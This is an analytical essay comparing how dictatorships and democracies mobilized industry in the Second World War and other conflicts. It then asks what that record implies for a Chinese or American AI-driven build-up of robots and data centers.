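Before the invasion, some people defect because they gain more by it than by serving, but the share of defectors stops rising at 10 percent, where both choices are equally good. If a panic briefly raises the share to 40 percent, people are again better off serving and return to it. If the share passes 50 percent, people are always better off defecting, and the war effort collapses. Harrison calls this threshold the point of collapse.

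Heavy losses make serving less rewarding, which brings the level where defection settles closer to the point of collapse. In the third row, defection settles at about 27 percent and collapse begins at only 33 percent, so a much smaller panic would be enough to cause it. In the last row, defecting is always more rewarding than serving, and collapse is certain. Harrison thinks the Soviet Union was in something like the third row's situation in 1942, when a small change in what people expected to gain could have decided the outcome.

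Many people acted as though defeat was likely. In mid-October 1941 crowds in Moscow rioted and looted, wrongly believing that Stalin had left. Collective farmers in several areas secretly agreed on how to divide up the fields. Thieves looted some of the trains carrying factories east. In July 1942 many soldiers fled the front near Rostov.

Stalin tried to make defection less attractive. An order of August 1941 punished the families of soldiers who let themselves be captured. Another, in July 1942, placed military police behind the lines to shoot men who retreated without permission. Courts often sentenced food thieves to death. The government also tried to control what people believed about the chances of defeat. It executed people for spreading defeatist rumors, some of them true, and closed Moscow and Leningrad to refugees who might describe what they had seen. It delayed evacuating civilians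 from Leningrad and Stalingrad for the same reason, which left more people in the path of the German army.

Hitler helped Stalin by offering Russians almost nothing. He intended to colonize the country, so peasants who seized land could not expect to keep it under German rule. In the north Caucasus, where the Germans did allow some collective farms to break up, more people collaborated. This supports the model, although the region's national grievances against Moscow may also explain the collaboration. If Hitler had made the same offer everywhere, Stalin's threats might not have been enough to prevent wider collaboration.

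The model cannot show how close the collapse was, because nobody can measure these gains. It also treats loyalty purely as a calculation. In his 1998 chapter, Harrison gives more weight to national feeling, which grew over a year or more as people learned how the Germans treated those they conquered. People who fight because the enemy has burned a neighboring village may keep fighting even when deserting would leave them better off. The gain from serving can include such feelings, but then the model explains less, since almost any decision to keep fighting would fit it.

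### The part played by Allied aid

American and British aid, mostly through the U.S. Lend-Lease program, added about 5 percent to Soviet resources in 1942 and 10 percent in 1943 and 1944. It cannot explain the speed of Soviet mobilization, because most of it arrived after arms output had neared its peak. But it may well have prevented a collapse. Without the 1942 imports, the country would have had about 11 percent less for all civilian purposes if war spending had stayed the same, when people were already starving.

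*Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* reports that over the whole war the United States sent the Soviet Union thousands of tanks and aircraft, hundreds of thousands of trucks, millions of tons of raw materials and thousands of machine tools. It also sent radios and a million miles of telephone cable, which Soviet planners had neglected while concentrating on steel and cement. Not having to make these goods let the Soviet Union keep more workers in other jobs.

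Stalin acknowledged the importance of the aid in a toast at the Tehran conference in 1943, telling his allies that without American machines "we would lose this war" (quoted in Gropman, *Industrial Mobilization*). A toast to an ally is weak evidence, but Nikita Khrushchev recalled that Stalin said much the same to him in private several times.

The pressure eased in 1943, after the victory at Stalingrad. Defense took 42 percent of the working population that year, down from 52 percent, partly because imports had replaced some Soviet production. Arms output continued to rise, and civilian industry began to recover. Food supplies did not improve, because each region the army liberated had more people than its ruined farms could feed.

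## How democracies and other dictatorships have compared

The record of other countries does not fit well with either the idea that central command shortens industrial conversion or the idea that dictatorship gets in the way. If dictatorship were a hindrance, Japan and Italy should have done about as badly as Germany. If central command shortened conversion, the United States and Britain should have been slower than the Soviet Union. These two democracies were converting their own industry at the same time, while also sending the Soviet Union some of the supplies that kept it going.

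### Five war economies on one curve

Harrison also fitted the logistic curve, y = k / (1 + e^(a + bt)), to arms output in three war economies besides Germany and the Soviet Union. b is negative, and a larger |b| means a steeper climb. Output rises from 10 percent of the ceiling k, when e^(a + bt) equals 9, to 90 percent, when it equals 1/9. Over that range a + bt falls by 2 ln 9, or 4.39, so the climb takes 4.39 / |b| years.

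The table leaves out Germany, which fits no sensible curve. The first row gives Harrison's b, and the other three follow from his parameters.

| | United States | Britain, First World War | Soviet Union | Britain, Second World War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | −1.80 | −1.56 | −1.32 | −1.01 |
| Years from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Date at half the ceiling | September 1942 | 1916 | November 1941 | August 1941 |
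| Output on entering the war, as share of peak | 23% | 4% | 39% | 14% |

Democracies had both the fastest and the slowest climbs, with the Soviet Union in between. Harrison adds that the differences among the four are not large.

The ranking also depends on where each country started. The United States was already at nearly a quarter of its peak when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, because it had been rearming and supplying Britain for over a year. The Soviet Union had been arming for more than a decade. Britain began its build-up before the war and continued it through the quiet first winter, so its curve is long and shallow. If we count instead from each country's entry into the war, the fitted curves reach 90 percent of the ceiling after about two years in the United States and the Soviet Union, and after about four in Britain.

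A smooth curve also fits the Soviet record badly in one respect, because Soviet output rose, collapsed during the evacuation and then rose sharply again. The curve averages out these swings and puts output in the last quarter of 1942 at 82 percent of its peak, but the true figure was above 95 percent. The Soviet recovery was therefore steeper than its b suggests.

The data are uneven too. The First World War curve rests on five annual figures, in which Harrison weighted rifles, guns, machine guns, tanks and aircraft equally. The British series for the Second World War lacks the first half of 1940, when a new government was taking over. I would not rely much on the order of the four, but the curves make it hard to argue that democracies convert their factories much more slowly than dictatorships.

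### Britain before and after 1939

Britain is the best democratic comparison, because it was about as rich as Germany and faced a similar danger. It was slow to decide. According to Harrison, rearmament began in 1935, after the government dropped a rule, in force since 1919, that planners should expect no major war for ten years. The government did not let rearmament interfere with normal trade until March 1938. Ministers planned for a war of "limited liability", with a navy and an air force but no large army, until Germany took Prague in March 1939.

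Ministers chose this delay themselves and were not forced into it by Parliament. Although many workers were unemployed, officials feared financial instability more than they feared Germany. Ministers also hoped to negotiate, though an elected government may well be more inclined to such hopes.

They did prepare in cheaper ways. Harrison's lectures, *World War II* (2019), describe a three-layered policy of appeasement, limited rearmament as a deterrent, and insurance in case both failed. The insurance included "shadow factories", spare plants that could start making aircraft when needed, and close study of what had gone wrong in 1914–18. By 1932 officials had decided on food price controls, and by 1936 they had a rationing scheme. Stephen Broadberry notes, in his collection with Harrison, that 50 million ration books were ready when war came.

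Britain then mobilized very fast. Its military burden rose by 38 percentage points of GDP between 1939 and 1941, compared with 29 for Germany. By 1940 Britain was building more aircraft than any other country. David Edgerton, in the same collection, credits specialized arms factories that the government had planned long before the war, so Britain, like the Soviet Union, drew on earlier investment.

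In May 1940, with France collapsing, the British Parliament took a single day to give the government control over all persons and property. The minister of labor could order anyone to do any job. In December 1941 Parliament extended conscription to unmarried women in their twenties, who could serve in the forces, in civil defense or in industry. Hitler's government never went that far with German women, though more of them were already working than in Britain.

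If democracies lose time waiting for consent, they probably lose most of it before legislators are frightened enough to pass an emergency law. Once frightened, legislators can pass such a law in an afternoon, and a factory that needed ten separate approvals in peacetime may then need none.

Broadberry's figures show British consumption falling from 79 percent of GDP in 1938 to 52 percent in 1943, a much deeper cut than in the First World War. The government taxed excess profits at 100 percent, merged civilian production into fewer factories, and allocated steel and workers centrally. By 1945 rationing covered about half of consumer spending.

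Britain therefore had a good deal of central command, but ran it by committee. The exception was Lord Beaverbrook, a newspaper owner whom Churchill made minister of aircraft production in 1940. Beaverbrook despised committees and got the credit for a "magical" rise in fighter output. Harrison's account resembles the revised view of Speer. He credits Beaverbrook's predecessors with the factories, programs and aircraft types, attributes much of the rest of the rise to the threat of invasion, and suggests that Beaverbrook's methods may have disrupted other industries.

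Britain also had help that Germany lacked. Subtracting net imports from war spending lowers its burden in 1940 from 48 percent of national income to 31. Edgerton thinks this dependence on overseas supply was a strength that historians have mistaken for a weakness. Imported food freed British workers for the arms industry, while Germany had to keep millions working on farms. From March 1941, American Lend-Lease let Britain stop exporting goods to earn dollars and convert the factories that made them to war work. Many other suppliers accepted payment in sterling that they could not spend until the war was over.

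Excluding net imports, Britain's military burden rose by 33 percentage points between 1939 and 1941, and Germany's by 20. Foreign supply therefore explains some of the speed of Britain's mobilization, but not why it was faster than Germany's.

The United States decided to mobilize later than the other major powers and organized the effort badly. By mid-1942 the government had issued war contracts worth more than the whole national product of 1941, and rival agencies were competing for the same materials. It took 18 months to set up a coherent system of controls. Yet the value of munitions output more than quadrupled between 1941 and 1942, and nearly doubled again the next year. The government never had to order industrial workers from one job to another. The country could tolerate the confusion because it was rich, far from the fighting and full of unused capacity, so its record is better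 evidence of the effects of wealth than of democracy.

### Japan and Italy

Japan and Italy were also authoritarian states that chose war, though the military dominated Japan's government and there was no single dictator like Mussolini. The table uses figures from Harrison to rank the six powers by their largest rise in military burden within two years.

| Country | Largest two-year rise, in percentage points | Years |
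|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 44 | 1940–42 |
| Japan | 43 | 1942–44 |
| Britain | 38 | 1939–41 |
| United States | 31 or 32 | 1941–43 |
| Germany | 29 | 1939–41 |
| Italy | 15 | 1939–41 |

Dictatorships hold the top two and bottom two places. But the Soviet rise was only about 23 points when corrected for the fall in national income, which is smaller than Britain's.

Italy never mobilized much, even though Mussolini had been in power for almost two decades and had no parliament to persuade. Its military spending peaked at 23 percent of GDP in 1941, about the share Germany and Japan had already reached in 1939, and then slipped as the war went against it. Danger led other countries to spend a larger share, but Italy's did not rise even when Allied troops landed there.

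Japan made a large shift, but very late. It had been fighting in China since 1937, and its burden was 22 percent in 1939 and only 33 percent in 1942, even though the government had centralized control of the economy by then. The burden jumped to 76 percent in 1944, and the economy collapsed the following year.

Harrison blames the loss of imports in both cases. Japan and Italy were small economies that depended on foreign coal, oil and metals, and when Allied navies cut off these supplies, government controls could not replace them. He concludes that detailed controls mattered less than keeping an economy connected under stress, so that food reached the factories and coal reached the power stations. The Soviet Union did this through coercion and collective farms, and Britain through shipping, rationing and farmers who responded to higher prices.

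Japan produced more than its reputation suggests. By Raymond Goldsmith's valuation, its munitions production rose sixfold between 1940 and 1944, and in 1942 it was half its 1944 level, as was Germany's. Phillips O'Brien, in Broadberry and Harrison's collection, points out that Japan made about as much steel as the Soviet Union in 1942 but used it for ships instead of tanks. Japan devoted 83 percent of its munitions spending to aircraft and naval equipment in 1944, compared with 33 percent for the Soviet Union, so tank counts are a poor way to compare their output.

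In the same collection, Tetsuji Okazaki attributes the growth of aircraft output at one Mitsubishi plant in Japan to a widening network of parts suppliers, much as outsourcing had helped Junkers. Bombing and an earthquake later broke up the network, and production collapsed.

In his lectures, Harrison advises anyone planning a twentieth-century war to start with either a wealthy free-market economy or totalitarian control and indifference to the harm done to one's own people. "Nothing in between made much difference," he writes. Italy and Japan were in between, because they were too poor to mobilize as Britain did and lacked the Soviet state's control over food. But the totalitarian half of his advice is based on only one country, the Soviet Union.

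### What larger samples show

To avoid relying on a handful of cases, political scientists have compared many countries over many years. Their results conflict, and nearly all the studies measure how much governments spend rather than how soon the weapons are ready.

The firmest finding is that democracies spend a smaller share of GDP on the military in peacetime. Brauner (2014) found this in up to 112 countries from 1960 to 2000, and found that the regime affects spending rather than the reverse. Blum (2020), in *Democracy's Third Wave and National Defense Spending*, followed 110 countries from 1972 to 2013, a period when many became democratic. Democratization reduced military spending relative to GDP by about 10 percent, so a country spending 4 percent of GDP would spend 3.6. When Blum used democracy's spread from neighboring countries to try to isolate its effect, the estimate doubled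 to about 20 percent. The effects build up over time to nearly three times that size.

A higher military budget does not always mean that a dictatorship is better prepared for war, because some of the money may not go toward producing weapons. Blum explains that autocrats also pay soldiers well to prevent coups and to have troops available against the opposition.

Two studies disagree outright on wartime effort. In *Defense effort and institutional theories of democratic peace and victory*, the political scientist Benjamin Goldsmith (not the Raymond Goldsmith who valued munitions) found that democracies made a greater wartime effort than other states between 1886 and 1997. He measured effort by military spending as a share of GDP and soldiers as a share of population. Political competition seemed to be the main reason for the difference. He found little sign that the size of the leader's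 winning coalition mattered, which is a problem for selectorate theory, the usual explanation of why elected leaders try harder.

*Keeping the Schools Open While the Troops are Away* (Carter and Palmer, 2015) examined all states from 1950 to 2001 and found that autocracies increased military spending more than democracies did during wars between states, and cut social spending more to pay for it. Autocracies also reduced military spending more afterward. *Regime type and interstate war finance*, also by Carter and Palmer, found the same pattern for nonmilitary spending in general.

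The periods the studies cover may explain much of this. Goldsmith's includes both world wars, in which Britain and the United States made an all-out effort. After 1950 democracies mostly fought smaller wars, often far from home, and had no reason to close schools for them. If so, the results reflect the stakes of the wars as much as the type of regime. But neither result looks very secure. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found no significant link between regime type and war effort, in either money or soldiers. According to Biles, Goldsmith replied that Reiter and Stam had used industrial statistics in place of GDP, but Biles notes that this would not explain their different result for soldiers.

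The ability to borrow and tax may matter more than elections. PRI (2021) describes research by Gary Cox and Mark Dincecco on states with and without credible budgets. Wartime spending rose about 38 percent above its peacetime level in states with credible budgets but hardly rose in the others, where rulers demanded labor and conscripts instead. The states with credible budgets won more than two thirds of their wars against those without. Dictatorships often struggle to make believable promises, but one that bankers trust could presumably raise the money too.

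Eloranta and Harrison (2006) reach a compatible result in *Correlates of Mobilization in the Two World Wars*, a preliminary draft that pools both wars. Richer countries were better at raising money for war, partly because they had better financial and political institutions. Neither income nor institutions explained much about how many troops a country raised. The simplest tests use 24 observations and include only one command economy, so the draft cannot separate these influences very well.

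### A Russian objection to Harrison

Much of this comparison rests on Harrison's work, but Kazenkov, Popov and Ermakov (2018) argue in *That is why Mark Harrison is “right and wrong”* that he exaggerates the influence of political systems. They attribute a high war burden mainly to the loss of GDP. As output falls, the army runs short and demands more. The government diverts more resources to it, which damages the civilian economy and reduces output further. This can continue until the country surrenders or finds help abroad.

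The evidence comes mainly from the First World War. In its last year of fighting, government spending was about half of GDP in Germany, Russia and France. Output had fallen in all three countries, though their political systems differed. Government spending was 35 percent of GDP in Britain and 17 percent in the United States, where output had grown.

But much of this pattern is arithmetic, because the same spending becomes a larger share of GDP when GDP falls. French GDP had dropped by 36 percent, so its 53.5 percent share equaled only 34 percent of prewar GDP. British GDP had risen by 15 percent, so its 35 percent share equaled 40 percent of prewar GDP. The corresponding figures are 41 percent for Germany and 34 percent for Russia. By this measure, Britain's effort was about as large as Germany's and larger than France's or Russia's, even though its economy had not collapsed. The Second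 World War doesn't fit the theory either, since British and German output both grew while their burdens passed 50 percent.

Kazenkov and colleagues' broader conclusion holds up better than their explanation, since the corrected figures still show no consistent divide between types of regime. Kazenkov and colleagues also make a fair point about motive. Russians in 1917 could imagine making peace by giving up some territory, while Soviet citizens faced an enemy who meant to destroy their country. Treating the two Russian war efforts as a test of two economic systems ignores this difference. The timing of foreign aid differed as well, since Western supplies reached Russia in quantity only in 1917, when the army was already exhausted.

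### Russia, Europe and Ukraine, 2022 to 2024

Central command appeared to have the advantage in the first years of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In early 2024, NATO officials estimated that Russia was making about 3 million artillery rounds a year, while the United States and Europe together could make about 1.2 million a year for Ukraine. In March 2023, the European Union had promised Ukraine a million shells within 12 months, but it delivered only about half of them on time. European firms were reluctant to build new production lines without long-term orders, which governments were slow to place.

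But Russia, unlike the European Union, was at war. It had also inherited large arms plants and enormous stockpiles from the Soviet Union, and many of the tanks it sent to the front were refurbished old ones. North Korea supplied shells, and China supplied components and machine tools. Russia's military spending rose from under 4 percent of GDP in 2021 to about 7 percent in 2024, a small increase by the standards of the 1940s.

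Ukraine is the more useful comparison because it was fighting for survival under an elected government, although martial law had suspended elections. Its military spending rose from about 3 percent of GDP to more than 30 percent. It made few drones before the invasion and, by its government's count, about two million in 2024. Hundreds of private firms built most of them, often with Chinese parts, and changed their designs within weeks when soldiers reported failures. Western money paid for much of Ukraine's budget, so the country could not have sustained this effort alone.

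Russia also expanded drone production quickly. It built a plant for Iranian-designed attack drones in the Alabuga special economic zone, east of Moscow, and was making thousands a year by 2024. Its old factories gave it a large advantage in making shells, which require heavy presses, explosives and years of investment. But a workshop can assemble small drones from commercial parts, and in making these, a government that could tell factories what to produce had no obvious lead over one that mostly bought from them.

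## Whether the record carries over to China and an AI-driven build-up

China today differs from both Nazi Germany and the wartime Soviet Union. It is at peace, it installs more factory robots than the rest of the world combined, and it leaves much of its investment to private firms and local governments. Some of these differences make fast Chinese mobilization more plausible than the wartime record suggests, and others make it less plausible.

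### A build-up without an invasion

Soviet tank output nearly quadrupled between 1941 and 1942, while the German army was deep inside the country and everyone could see what defeat would mean. An AI build-up might begin with no greater threat than a rival company's announcement. The Soviet increase is therefore weak evidence of what the Chinese government could get from its people in peacetime.

But peace probably slows democracies more. Britain and the United States converted their factories quickly once they had decided to, but they waited until the danger was obvious. Hitler and Stalin had both rearmed for years before the war, so the 1940s support the forecast on how long states take to decide. If the danger in an AI race never becomes that obvious, democracies may never use the emergency powers that made them fast, while a centralized state can start anyway.

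Rivalry itself might create alarm, which could help either the American or Chinese government. Yang cites research showing that external threats reduced political division in the United States during the Cold War, and that the Second World War spurred American technology. He expects confrontation with the West to unite China in a similar way.

Possible job losses from robots also give Chinese leaders a reason for caution that Stalin lacked in 1942. *Embodied AI*, a 2026 report from the German think tank MERICS, cites estimates that robots could replace at least 70 percent of China's manufacturing jobs. Youth unemployment is already around 17 percent, and the country's nearly 300 million migrant workers typically have no safety net. Mason made a similar argument about Germany, that fear of the workers slowed rearmament. The Nazi regime shifted its resources to war anyway, and Beijing has so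 far pressed ahead with robots too.

### The robots China already has

China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, or 54 percent of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). The number at work in its factories had doubled in three years to just over 2 million. In 2025 China installed another 354,000, or 59 percent of the total, according to *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua. The United States installed about 38,500 that year, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report on the same data, so China installed about nine times as many. Installations in the European Union fell by 11 percent, according to Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026).

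This advantage does not depend on how fast people obey orders. The wartime record suggests that it matters a great deal, since both Speer and the Soviet leaders got most of their extra weapons from existing plants and machines. But it is an advantage for China rather than for centralized states in general, because a democracy with the same factories would have it too.

Defenders of central command could point out that the Chinese state helped create this capacity. Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, cite a report that the government allocated more than $20 billion in robotics subsidies in late 2024 and early 2025. But they think commercial causes were probably more important. China has an enormous number of manufacturers who want robots, and the materials for a robotic arm cost less than half as much there as in the United States. China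 leads mainly because it has so many factories. It has only 166 robots for every 10,000 factory workers, while South Korea, a democracy, has 1,220.

The totals also overstate how useful China's robots would be in an industrial explosion, because most are fixed machines that do a single job. China made 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, about 90 percent of the world's output, but the founder of UBTech, a leading maker, says they are only half as efficient as people.

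Chinese robot makers also depend on foreign suppliers. MERICS reports that most major ones use chips or software from the American company Nvidia, and that a few German and Japanese firms supply 90 percent of the special ball screws robots need for precise movement. Tight government control did not save Japan's war economy once it lost its imports. China is replacing foreign parts quickly and has a far larger industrial base than Japan had, so an embargo would probably do less damage, but it could still delay the most advanced robots.

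### How far China resembles the wartime dictatorships

Yang calls the Soviet system and Mao's China "Autocracy 1.0", in which leaders rule by fear and know little about the country. From the 1980s to the early 2010s, China moved toward "Autocracy 2.0", which relies more on economic rewards. Local party secretaries compete with others of the same rank for promotion, and those whose areas grow fastest are much more likely to get it. This gives them a reason to help local firms rather than plunder them, which partly makes up for the ruler's inability to make believable promises. The central government also tolerates many small protests and critical posts because they reveal problems that local officials would rather hide.

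Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) makes a similar argument. The political scientist Samuel Huntington described a "king's dilemma", in which a ruler who keeps tight control stifles growth, and one who loosens it risks being overthrown. The paper argues that China's leaders escaped this dilemma by keeping political control while allowing private business, foreign investment and study abroad. The Soviet economy was never even half the size of the American one, while China's is as large by some measures. China's rise is good evidence that a dictatorship can innovate, which many people doubted twenty years ago, but it took decades, so it doesn't show that a dictatorship can change direction quickly.

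| | Germany, 1939–44 | Soviet Union, 1941–45 | China today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of industry | Mostly private | The state | Private firms and the state |
| Who competes for resources | Ministries and armed services | Ministries, with the GKO as referee | Provinces, cities and firms |
| What a manager has to fear | Losing contracts, or occasionally the plant | Arrest | Sudden new rules, or a price war |
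| Weak point in supply | Oil, food and labor | Food and labor | Advanced chips and precision parts |

China's mix of private ownership and state direction is closer to Nazi Germany's than to the Soviet Union's, but neither wartime dictatorship had anything much like the competition between China's local governments. Much of China's industrial growth came from local officials who could choose how to reach a goal. People who forecast fast Chinese mobilization usually assume instead that everyone below will carry out an order from the top.

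Those officials often choose the same industries. Much of the public money for robotics comes from provinces and cities. Beijing and Guangzhou have each set up a fund of about $1.4 billion, and Shenzhen, Shanghai and many others have set up funds too. China had 2,543 development zones by 2018, according to *Location Is Everything*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. It describes a study of 110 industrial parks, 30 percent of which brought no productivity gains to the surrounding area. Officials with good political connections were more likely to get a park, and parks placed for political reasons did less for the economy. The government could also put a special economic zone for robot factories in the wrong city for political reasons.

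Duplication also spreads production experience across too many companies. About 150 Chinese companies are making humanoid robots. If they had split the 2025 output of about 12,800 robots equally, each would have built about 85. If the labor needed per robot falls by 20 percent each time a company's total output doubles, a single company's 12,800th robot would need only a fifth as much labor as its 85th. The real loss is smaller because a few companies build most of the robots. Germany lost efficiency in much the same way by making so many types of aircraft.

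On the other hand, Soviet leaders in 1942 already knew that the T-34 worked, so they gave up little by building few types of tank. Nobody yet knows what a general-purpose factory robot should look like, or whether it needs legs. With 150 companies trying different designs, China is more likely to find a good one. It went through something similar with electric cars. Miao (2026) reports in *China's Emerging Economic Engine* that only about one in ten of the 487 makers China had in 2018 was still selling passenger cars by 2023. The survivors relied more on scale and rapid design changes than on continued protection. Such waste may be worth accepting for the sake of speed while the right design is unknown. But a property slump has weakened local governments' finances since 2021, so they may struggle to pay for another round.

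Yang thinks China may be drifting back toward Autocracy 1.0. Since 2012, an anti-corruption campaign has left more than 4.7 million officials arrested or with stalled careers, and loyalty in carrying out central policy now predicts promotion much better than before. The government has also suddenly imposed regulations on online payments, gaming, private tutoring and ride-sharing, and investors have grown more cautious. Thousands of regional and industry plans must now also align with the national five-year plan, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China makes AI powered robots core of national strategy*.

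If this continues, Chinese officials would probably carry out an order to build robots faster than they would have in 2010. They would also be less likely to try something different or to report that the order was a mistake. China would then more closely resemble the centralized state in the forecasts, but also the Soviet Union of early 1941, where nobody could safely plan for a deep invasion.

### American votes against data centers

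American voters have recently shown how the need for consent can delay an AI build-up. On 3 November 2026 they favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Nine of those 40 results were non-binding. Voters approved five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. In Wilmington, Ohio, they refused four times to rezone residential land for industry. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for large developments.

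Voters worried about water, electricity, noise and land, according to Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, 71 percent of people polled in October supported a temporary ban on new data centers.

Some state governments had already acted. New York introduced a one-year moratorium in July, and the industry feared other states would copy it, according to *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026). In August, Pennsylvania's governor restricted data centers by executive order after his proposal stalled in the legislature, according to *Shapiro signs executive order restricting data center development* (Zimmermann, 2026). His order fits the usual argument for central command, that executives can act faster than legislatures, but he used that speed to slow construction.

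These votes are good evidence for the veto argument, but a company that one town turns away can try another. If it needs one of ten towns to agree, it has a 97 percent chance of finding a site even if each town is 30 percent likely to say yes (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But this assumes the towns decide independently, and 40 results out of 41 suggest that opposition is spreading across the country.

The federal government has tried to get around local opposition, and in July 2025 the president issued an order on *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. When Boulder City, Nevada, refused to allow a data center on city land, the developer turned to federal land nearby. A federal agency approved the project there in June 2026 by amending a permit for a solar farm, without public comment or a new environmental review. This shortcut has so far saved no time. *Is the Trump administration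 illegally authorizing data centers on public land?* (Groetzinger 2026), written for a conservation group, reports that an administrative judge froze the approval in September and that the agency then asked to withdraw it. In November the city's voters rejected a measure to allow data centers in another area.

Emergency powers work better during an actual emergency. In June 2026, after war with Iran had drained American missile stocks, the president invoked the Defense Production Act to increase weapons production (The National, *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies*, 2026), declaring that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense" (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*). The Energy Department has since used funds from the same law for the power grid (Boudreau, *DOE turns to defense funds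 to squeeze more from power grid*, 2026).

People disagree about how much further a president could go. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties already use the law to subsidize favored industries by defining defense ever more broadly. Overcash (2026) argues in *How Trump can fight data center bans* that the president already has the legal tools to override state moratoriums. Data centers are so unpopular that state governments are less likely to override their own towns, according to Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026).

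In 1940, the British Parliament suspended ordinary rights in a single day because almost everyone agreed the country was in danger. A president who declared an AI emergency now would be overruling people who had just voted the other way. So a centralized state probably has an advantage in building data centers in peacetime, but would lose much of it in a crisis the public recognized.

Not all of the delay is waste, though. In October 2026, a federal emergency order allowed a power distributor to make large customers switch to backup supplies to prevent blackouts, according to *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026). A government that overrode every objection might build data centers it could not power, much as new factories in Germany stood idle in 1917 for lack of coal.

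### AI as a central planner

Soviet planners in 1934 could balance supply and demand for only 105 goods. An AI planner could handle far more, but few of the wartime delays came from a lack of calculation. German officers kept changing designs because they wanted better weapons. Soviet ministries argued for 87 days over a site for the ZIS truck factory because they wanted the same buildings. An AI could have proposed a fair division in minutes, but someone would still have had to impose it on the ministries that lost out.

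AI could do more about false reports. If cameras counted the engines leaving a factory, the offices that pass the count upward could not add 10 percent to it. Such checks could help in China, where Grant-Chapman and colleagues warn that firms have reason to exaggerate their robot purchases to collect subsidies, and that start-ups may inflate their sales. According to MERICS, Chinese factories made 556,000 industrial robots in 2025, but by Xinhua's figures Chinese suppliers installed only 195,000 in the country. Exports and different definitions may account for most of the gap, but some of it could be exaggeration. An AI could check such claims against data on shipments and electricity use, unless the officials who would look bad also controlled that data.

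People also hide what they think, but Yang describes how technology already reduces this problem for the Chinese government. The messaging service WeChat can block a message without telling the sender, so users don't learn which subjects to avoid, and they keep revealing their views. Police forces that bought facial recognition AI saw less unrest afterward. With such tools, the government can allow more open discussion at less risk to itself. But the tools also make repression easier, and Yang thinks this could tempt leaders to return to ruling by fear, which would make people less willing to say what they think.

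A dictator could ask an AI questions that no subordinate would dare to answer. With such a system, Stalin might have learned in 1940 that the border would not hold. Although the AI would have no career to protect, its developers would, and they might train it to agree with the leader. Even if its advice were honest, the dictator could ignore it, and it would not make his promises to investors believable.

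Democracies could use the same planning tools but would probably gain less, because their governments already learn much of what dictators struggle to find out from elections and a free press. Delays in democracies come more from people refusing consent than from a lack of information. An AI could draft an environmental review in an hour, but it could not change the minds of voters in Wilmington. AI might therefore do more to fix the typical weakness of dictatorships than the typical weakness of democracies, which is a modest reason to expect centralized states to do better in an AI build-up than they did in the 1940s.

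However, growth could make it easier for companies to buy consent. Some of the November measures set terms instead of imposing bans. Perry, Ohio, for example, voted to require financial guarantees from data center developers that want certain tax incentives. If AI made an economy grow very fast, companies could offer much more generous terms and still make a profit.

### What a head start is worth

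The cost of a delay depends on how fast industry is growing. If output doubles every T months, a head start of h months multiplies a country's relative output by

2^(h/T)

A country can also start with more capacity. If capacity doubles every T months, starting with C times as much as a rival is equivalent to a head start of T × log₂ C months. With yearly doubling, roughly the pace that Binder, and Davidson and Hadshar, expect at first, a six-month head start is equivalent to having 1.41 times the rival's capacity, and a threefold lead in capacity is equivalent to a head start of 19 months.

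| Doubling time | Value of a six-month head start | Head start equal to a threefold lead in capacity | Head start equal to a ninefold lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.19 times | 38 months | 76 months |
| 12 months | 1.41 times | 19 months | 38 months |
| 6 months | 2 times | 9.5 months | 19 months |
| 3 months | 4 times | 4.8 months | 9.5 months |

When growth is slow, a country that already has the factories is hard to catch. As growth speeds up, the same lead in capacity amounts to fewer months of growth, and quick decisions matter more. A delay as long as the 87-day argument over ZIS would leave a country's output about 15 percent below its potential if output doubles every year, but nearly 50 percent below if it doubles every three months. If the doubling time shortens from a year to three months during the build-up, a country six months behind its rival on the same path will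 see the gap in output widen from 1.41-fold to fourfold.

China installed about nine times as many new robots as the United States in 2025, but its lead in industry as a whole is much smaller, because robots are only one part of what a factory needs. Counting US allies also narrows the gap. China installed only 1.44 times as many robots as the rest of the world combined, a lead of about six months if installations double every year.

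The effects of a delay and a gap in starting capacity multiply. If China started with three times America's capacity and American permits took a year longer, China would be ahead by a factor of six with capacity doubling every year, and by a factor of 48 with it doubling every quarter. An American lead in AI could offset some of the delay if it let American factories start earlier.

These calculations assume that both countries grow at the same rate once they start. Suppose China began with three times America's capacity, but its output doubled every 20 months because of poor investments and a chip shortage, while America's doubled every 12. The United States would catch up in about four years. If American output instead doubled every 20 months because Americans consumed half of it, and China's doubled every 12, China's lead would grow from threefold to about ninefold over the same four years.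 In the first year, though, the difference in growth rates would change the gap by a factor of only 1.32, less than a six-month head start would.
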